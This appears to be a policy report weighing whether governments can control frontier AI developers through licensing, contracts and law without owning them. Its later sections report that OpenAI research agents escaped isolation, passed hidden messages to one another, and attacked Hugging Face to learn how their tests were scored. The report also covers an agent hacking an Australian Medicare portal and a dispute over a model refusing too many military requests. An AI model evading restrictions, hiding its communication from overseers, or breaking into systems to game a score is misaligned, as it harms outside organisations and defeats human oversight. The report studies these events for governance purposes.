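Even if these states acted together, they would mainly have power over developers. If the US government forbade exports, a developer would have to disobey its own government to satisfy foreign customers. To change US policy, allies would need to withhold something the United States needs, such as the Dutch machines used to make advanced chips, and that could damage alliances they depend on for defence.

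### Domestic and open-weight models

Nobody can withdraw a model with published weights, which is an advantage for a state worried about losing access. Adapting such a model is also far cheaper than training one from scratch, and Australia's committee recommended public support for this work.

How much capability a state gives up by relying on open-weight models is disputed. Hurel is cautious about the common estimate that they lag by a few months. She writes that some now come close to the frontier on cybersecurity benchmarks, but that closed models are still better at the hardest reasoning about how to exploit a flaw. Skilled operators and good supporting software can make up part of the difference. The gap may hardly matter for translating documents or answering routine questions, but it matters much more to an agency defending its networks against an attacker with the best model.

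Relying on Chinese open-weight models creates a different dependence, because their developers could stop publishing new ones. A government would also have to check each model for hidden weaknesses and political censorship before trusting it with sensitive work.

Building a domestic supplier avoids some of these problems at a much higher price. Australian technology companies told a Senate committee in October that the government should buy from local firms even if it had to bypass free trade agreements (Hendry 2026, *'Get serious' on sovereign AI, tech leaders urge Canberra*). These firms would gain from the policy, which could provoke retaliation. The Australian Academy of Science's *Australia must leverage the benefits of the AI boom* identifies a shortage of public computing power as a more basic problem, and proposes to pay for more with a 2.5 per cent levy on the revenue of AI companies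 and data centre operators. Most of the chips would still come from foreign suppliers.

A domestic model would not have kept OpenAI's agent out of the Medicare portal. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the system was old and that the government has since asked for its data to be moved to a better-protected platform. Official advice reported in iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* is that Australian agencies don't need the most advanced models to stay protected and should first fix long-neglected security basics. Yet Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, says attackers now exploit a newly found flaw within about ten hours, down from two and a half years. At that speed, agencies may need AI to find and repair flaws in time, and a somewhat weaker model they can always run could be more useful than a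 better one that another government can withdraw.

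## Can these instruments replace ownership? The arguments for and against

The US government has an option that Britain and Australia lack. The leading developers are American companies, so Congress could nationalise them. Someone who thinks this unnecessary can argue as follows:

1. A state needs to see what developers build, use it, direct how they build it and stop it when it is dangerous. Ownership matters only as a means to these ends.
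2. Access agreements, contracts, orders and laws already give the state most of this.
3. Each instrument makes the others more effective.
4. Ownership would add more cost than power.
5. The state can therefore do without ownership.

The opening premise is hard to deny, but the four abilities cover only what a state can specify in advance. In Grossman and Hart's theory, an owner also decides matters that nobody thought to specify. A statute can give the state some of this power if it lets officials act against any serious risk, and the EU's AI Act comes close to this. No US federal law comes close, so in the American case the premise depends on a law that Congress hasn't passed.

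The existing instruments give the state some abilities more fully than others. The Pentagon can choose from eight suppliers. CAISI sees models before release, though usually when they are nearly finished. Officials held back three models in June 2026, but the order against two of them relied on a reading of export law that no court has confirmed. The state has had the least success in directing developers. Its clearest known success is the stricter filter on Fable 5, which took a worldwide shutdown to obtain.

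A president can also influence a company without any formal instrument. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November over an affair with a woman whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset, and the board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump had lobbied it directly. The board had reportedly been preparing to remove him, so Trump's lobbying seems to have had real influence. But it only kept Huang in his job and did not make any chip or model safer.

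The instruments reinforce one another, because test results give officials grounds for an order and the threat of an order gives companies a reason to accept tests. They also conflict. In 2026 the Pentagon excluded Anthropic partly because its model might refuse too many requests, while the Commerce Department took two of the company's models off the market because they might refuse too few. Officials can defend both decisions, since soldiers and the public need different safeguards, but a developer training its next model would struggle to tell which fault the government is more likely to punish.

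Nationalisation could drive away researchers, slow the work and make political misuse easier. These drawbacks count against nationalisation only if the state can get the power it lacks with less harm. Most of the evidence that the state can do this comes from other industries.

### Industries that governments control without owning

Governments closely supervise several dangerous or strategically important industries in which private companies own the assets. The United States offers three examples.

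| Industry | Permission a company needs | Who inspects | What it needs from the state | How the state can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | A federal licence | Resident inspectors | The licence, and a legal cap on its liability for accidents | An order to shut the plant |
| Large banks | A charter | Resident examiners | Deposit insurance and emergency loans | Orders to limit business; takeover of a failing bank |
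| Arms makers | A licence for each export | Government staff in factories | Most of its orders | Cancelled orders; refused export licences |
| Frontier AI | None for an ordinary release | Testers, by agreement | Building permits and, for secret work, clearances | Export controls of uncertain reach; requests |

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant and can order a plant to close. Congress let private firms into nuclear power in 1954 only under federal licence, according to an opinion piece in Common Dreams. The government kept ownership of the fuel for another ten years. An inspector can compare a reactor with its licensed design, which changes little over decades. Frontier models have no fixed design, so inspectors inside an AI company would need to work more like researchers, judging new abilities as they appeared.

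Bank examiners are a closer match, because a bank's risks can also change in weeks. Examiners work inside the largest US banks all year and can read almost any record. Their agencies can order a bank to raise capital or drop a line of business. If a bank fails, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation takes it over, often within a weekend. The state can leave banks in private hands partly because it can take control of one at short notice.

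Even these powers don't guarantee a good result. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023 although examiners had already found weaknesses in how it managed risk. The Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that the examiners had not made the bank fix the problems quickly enough.

Arms makers mostly obey the Pentagon because it is their main customer, but frontier developers earn very little of their revenue from it. The Pentagon also depends on arms makers, even though it is their main customer. By its own count, mergers since the 1990s have reduced the number of its main aerospace and defence contractors from 51 to five.

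The comparisons therefore support only the narrower claim that a state can govern a dangerous industry without owning it if it has licences, inspectors with legal powers, and something the companies cannot do without. A bank that lost its deposit insurance would lose its depositors within days, so examiners seldom have to make threats. American frontier AI developers need much less from the US government than banks do.

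The Common Dreams piece argues that Congress should supply the missing law. A frontier developer would need a federal licence before any public share offering, with independent evaluation before deployment and a power to pause training that no supply contract could override. The piece argues that licensing made the drug, aviation and nuclear industries safer without destroying them. The nuclear example is the least convincing, because American companies began building very few reactors after the late 1970s, though people disagree about how much licensing was to blame.

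### The case against

Those who doubt that a state can manage without ownership can reply with an argument of their own:

1. Developers can withdraw access that they give voluntarily.
2. The state depends on a few suppliers and cannot punish them without hurting itself.
3. Developers make their most important decisions during training and internal use, which outsiders barely reach.
4. Officials know less about the models than developers do.
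5. Companies shape the state's choices through lobbying, advisers and shared staff.
6. The state therefore cannot get from outside what ownership would give it.

The conclusion follows only if ownership would solve these problems better than a law would.

No developer is known to have withdrawn from government testing, and in 2026 the companies mostly offered more access. But that year, several break-ins by their models and the overnight shutdown of a competitor's product gave them strong reasons to cooperate, and those reasons could fade. President Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

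A law would remove the problem as effectively as ownership. Under the American AI Security Act, which a Democrat and a Republican introduced in the House on 10 November, developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before release, along with information about training and safety tests. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains that the agency would have 30 days for its review, with a possible extension of another 30, and that a developer could generally release a model only after carrying out the agency's recommendations. If the agency missed its deadline, however, the company could go ahead, so an understaffed agency could lose its power over releases.

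The bill may never pass. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but without the two-thirds majorities needed to override a presidential veto. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports bipartisan interest in AI rules but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain.

The Pentagon's experience gives some support to both sides of the argument about dependence. Fortune (2026) reported that in mid-June the Pentagon claimed to have moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models since the dispute over military use. The Pentagon had a reason to make the change sound easy, but if the figure is roughly right, a determined customer can reduce its reliance on one company within months. It can do little, however, about how few companies can replace that one. Ownership would not help with this either,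 because a state with a single national laboratory would have one supplier, although that supplier could not refuse its orders.

### Work that outsiders see late

Most of a developer's computing goes into work that customers never see. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that training, research and internal use took at least $5.9 billion of Anthropic's $8.95 billion computing bill in the first half of 2026, while serving paying customers took $2.4 billion. A check just before release comes too late to prevent an accident during training, research or internal use.

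The Hugging Face breach prompted the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system. As written, the bill would probably not apply to that breach. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that it covers systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing. The breach began in a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The fine for defying an emergency order is $20 million a day, less than a sixth of the daily revenue of a company that takes in $47 billion a year.

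A better-drafted bill could avoid these faults. California already requires large developers to report on the risks of internal use. A licence could also include checkpoints before training and before internal use, like those Hastings-Woodhouse designed for a government project.

Faster research may be harder to legislate for. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude carries out. The scale runs from level 0, where AI is not involved, to level 5, where AI works without any human involvement. At level 4, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude had reached level 4 for 26 per cent of the work by August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. No area had reached level 5.

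The index is a rough guide. Anthropic devised it and applied it to its own internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to judge AI's work. Anthropic could also benefit from a high figure because it sells AI for research. Even so, the change in six months would be small only if the measure were badly wrong.

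If a developer produces a new generation of models every six months, a one-month government review takes up a sixth of the cycle. If AI-led research shortens the cycle to two months, the same review takes up half of it. The developer then has far more reason to resist the delay, and officials may have to choose between a superficial review and greatly slowing the whole industry.

Evaluators' tests may go out of date as quickly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a benchmark that asks AI systems to reproduce the results of published research. The systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024, and fifteen months later they scored too high for the benchmark to measure further improvement.

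A government inspector on site would also have to rely on the company's automated filters, because AI agents now do more work than people can read. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform. An automated monitor checked each action beforehand and blocked one decision in 47,000, for a total of more than 21,000 blocks that month. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reached a person.

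Officials could use AI to keep up, as developers do, and could require every company to publish such figures. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic plans to keep publishing its own figures and to have outside evaluators monitor the main ones. Ownership would not let people read faster. It would let a state order its laboratory to slow down, but a law could require that of every developer.

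### What officials can find out

An outside investigator usually learns only what the developer allows. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, for an independent analysis. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI limited the request to events between 7 and 13 July. This excluded the earlier incidents during training. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' report.

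The investigators report that they took no payment for the work, that they received over a thousand unredacted transcripts, and that OpenAI removed nothing important without saying so. A thorough investigation would still need much more. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts, staff interviews, and searches of the training data for similar behaviour.

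An owner could order all of this. In principle, the European Commission could too under the AI Act, if the Act covered the incident. An owner and a regulator can both compel a company to answer, so here too the useful comparison is between voluntary access and legal power.

### How companies influence the state

Developers can shape the rules that are supposed to restrain them. They appear to have helped soften the White House review, they advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy, and they and their investors spend money on elections. Leading the Future, a political fund that favours light regulation, launched in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

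Some people also hold roles in both government and the technology industry. David Sacks advised the White House on AI while he remained a partner in a venture capital firm. In June 2025 the US Army made four technology executives part-time lieutenant colonels to advise it, among them Kevin Weil, then of OpenAI, and Andrew Bosworth of Meta. Officials therefore often get advice on AI from people whose employers or investments stand to gain from it, though this doesn't prove that any official did a company a favour.

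A government that avoided such people would have few experts left. CAISI has already lost one director, Collin Burns, partly because of his past at Anthropic. Companies also cannot simply buy the political outcomes they want. In one exit poll after the November elections, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres.

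Ownership would change this influence but not end it. The managers of a state laboratory would still want a larger budget and fewer checks, and they would already be inside the government. Ministers would depend on them for advice about what the models could do. They would also depend on them for advice about China's progress, unless there were a separate office like the one Hastings-Woodhouse proposes.

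### Commitments that make a pause expensive

Companies may also become harder to restrain because they have promised suppliers so much money. The Common Dreams piece argues that Anthropic's computing contracts give it a powerful incentive to resist any pause, even one its own safety researchers recommend. Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* confirms the figures behind this claim from a confidential draft of the company's prospectus, which shows that Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade with six partners.

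| Partner | Amount ($ billion) | Can Anthropic get out of it? |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (equipment leases) | 161.2 | Largely not |
| Google | at least 111.1 | No, it pays whether or not it uses the service |
| Amazon | 110 | No, on similar terms |
| xAI | up to 84.5 | Largely yes, with 90 days' notice |
| Microsoft | 31.4 | Only if Microsoft seriously breaks the contract |
| AMD | more than 20 | Terms not reported |

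The Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft agreements add up to $413.7 billion, which matches the company's statement that about 80 per cent of the total is non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. Spread evenly over ten years, the payments would be about $3.4 billion a month. That is more than twice the EU's maximum fine of $1.41 billion for a company with Anthropic's revenue, and the company would owe it every month whether or not officials let it release a model.

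Later totals are higher but not directly comparable. The public version of the prospectus, filed on 26 October, blacked out the overall sum. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* warns against treating outside estimates as fixed liabilities. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*, citing Fortune, gives a figure from an updated version that covers commitments through 2045.

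Anthropic could afford a short pause in development. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and it could keep selling its existing models and use idle machines for safety research. A long halt would be harder to afford, because the company has ordered computing power for a business much larger than its present one. Tom's Hardware calculates that Anthropic's five largest computing deals would cost an average of about $103 billion a year once delivered, more than twice its annualized revenue in mid-2026.

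These bills make a developer more eager to end a shutdown, so an official who orders one may get concessions sooner. But they also spread the damage beyond the developer. Broadcom could have to cover up to about $43 billion if Anthropic failed to pay for one set of leases, and the Columbia University economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh warns that such guarantees may concentrate risk in the wider financial system. If ordinary households also hold the shares through their pension funds, a president who stops a developer will hurt voters. The threat then resembles the one in the invented army contract, which would have hurt the state almost as much as the developer.

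Nationalisation would not cancel the contracts. The state would have to pay for them, and its finance ministry would have its own reasons to keep the machines in use. A licensing law passed before companies sign such contracts would work better, because suppliers and lenders could then write the possibility of a pause into their terms.

### Influence over a developer is not control of its systems

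All these arguments depend on the assumption that developers can make their models do what the developers have agreed to. The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 casts doubt on it.

In May and June, OpenAI trained several research models that it did not plan to release. Many of the agents in training were supposed to work alone and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that they found ways around both restrictions and began leaving one another messages in a shared internal software service. The first message dates from 12 May, and an OpenAI team noticed some of this activity later that month.

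On 4 July the agents used the service so heavily that it went down. Security staff's repair accidentally erased the messages, and OpenAI resumed testing the models' hacking skills. The leaders who handled the outage did not understand that agents had been communicating. Within days, agents had set up a new message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

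Many of the agents had impossible tasks. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the new board. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, hoping to find out how their test was automatically scored. Some agents recognised that this was outside their task and continued anyway. They had also misunderstood the scoring, so the attack could not have improved their results.

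OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, 68 days after the first message. The company began stopping the test runs that day and linked them to the attack the next day. It later locked away the weights of the model mainly responsible and delayed some of its training.

OpenAI owned the models and had the legal right to switch them off, which it did once it understood what was happening. Until then, one team had seen part of the problem but the people in charge had not connected it with the outage, and a change of owner would not have given them that knowledge.

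A state-owned laboratory would have the same difficulty predicting what a model will do during a test. In a much smaller episode in July, models being tested by the UK AISI acted against real people and organisations. Its staff had misjudged what the models would do, even though they are public servants with no product to sell.

Supporters of ownership can fairly answer that a government laboratory might run such tests on a network with no outside connection, as it would with secret weapons work. This could well have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. But a regulator could require the same isolation of a private company, so this is an argument for strict isolation rather than for ownership. Agents on an isolated network could also still interfere with the laboratory's own machines, as OpenAI's agents did with OpenAI's.

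### If the state had owned the developers in 2026

Suppose the US government had owned Anthropic, OpenAI and the other leading American developers throughout 2026, with the same staff and the same models. The argument that follows rests on reasoning alone, because nobody can observe that year. A state that had owned the companies for long would also probably have built different models.

Under government ownership, the dispute over military use would have ended sooner. If the Pentagon had held Anthropic's shares, Hegseth could have ordered the company to remove the two prohibitions. If the Commerce Department had held them, he would have had to persuade another cabinet member or the president. Dario Amodei could have resigned, but he could not have refused the order. Anthropic's lawsuits would hardly have been possible, because they depended on the company being separate from the government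 and having rights against it. The order would not have made Claude any more reliable in an autonomous weapon.

Ownership would have helped most with the order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials could have withdrawn the models without claiming that a foreigner using a chatbot receives an export. They could also have kept Mythos 5 running for the organisations that use it to defend software, because an order that did not mention nationality would not have forced a complete shutdown. The new filter would have taken about as long to train, since the same engineers would have done the work. GPT-5.6 would probably have reached the public at about the same time, because OpenAI did what officials asked anyway. A government counting on the revenue might also have hesitated to stop either company.

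If the government had owned OpenAI, the attack on Hugging Face might still have happened, unless the government had isolated the tests. The aftermath would have been different, because a government system would have broken into a private company. Hugging Face reported the intrusion publicly on 16 July, and OpenAI admitted its role five days later. A government could have classified its role and might never have let METR and Redwood in.

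The effect of state ownership on the Medicare disclosure is the hardest to guess. OpenAI waited about four weeks to tell Australia, whereas a US agency could have telephoned its Australian counterpart the same day. But the agency would have had a strong reason to delay, because it would have had to admit that an American government system had broken into an ally's health portal. Australia would certainly have had less recourse. Its parliamentary committee could question an OpenAI executive in Sydney, and its government can plan penalties for private developers. A foreign government can often claim immunity from another country's courts, and its officials need not appear for questioning.
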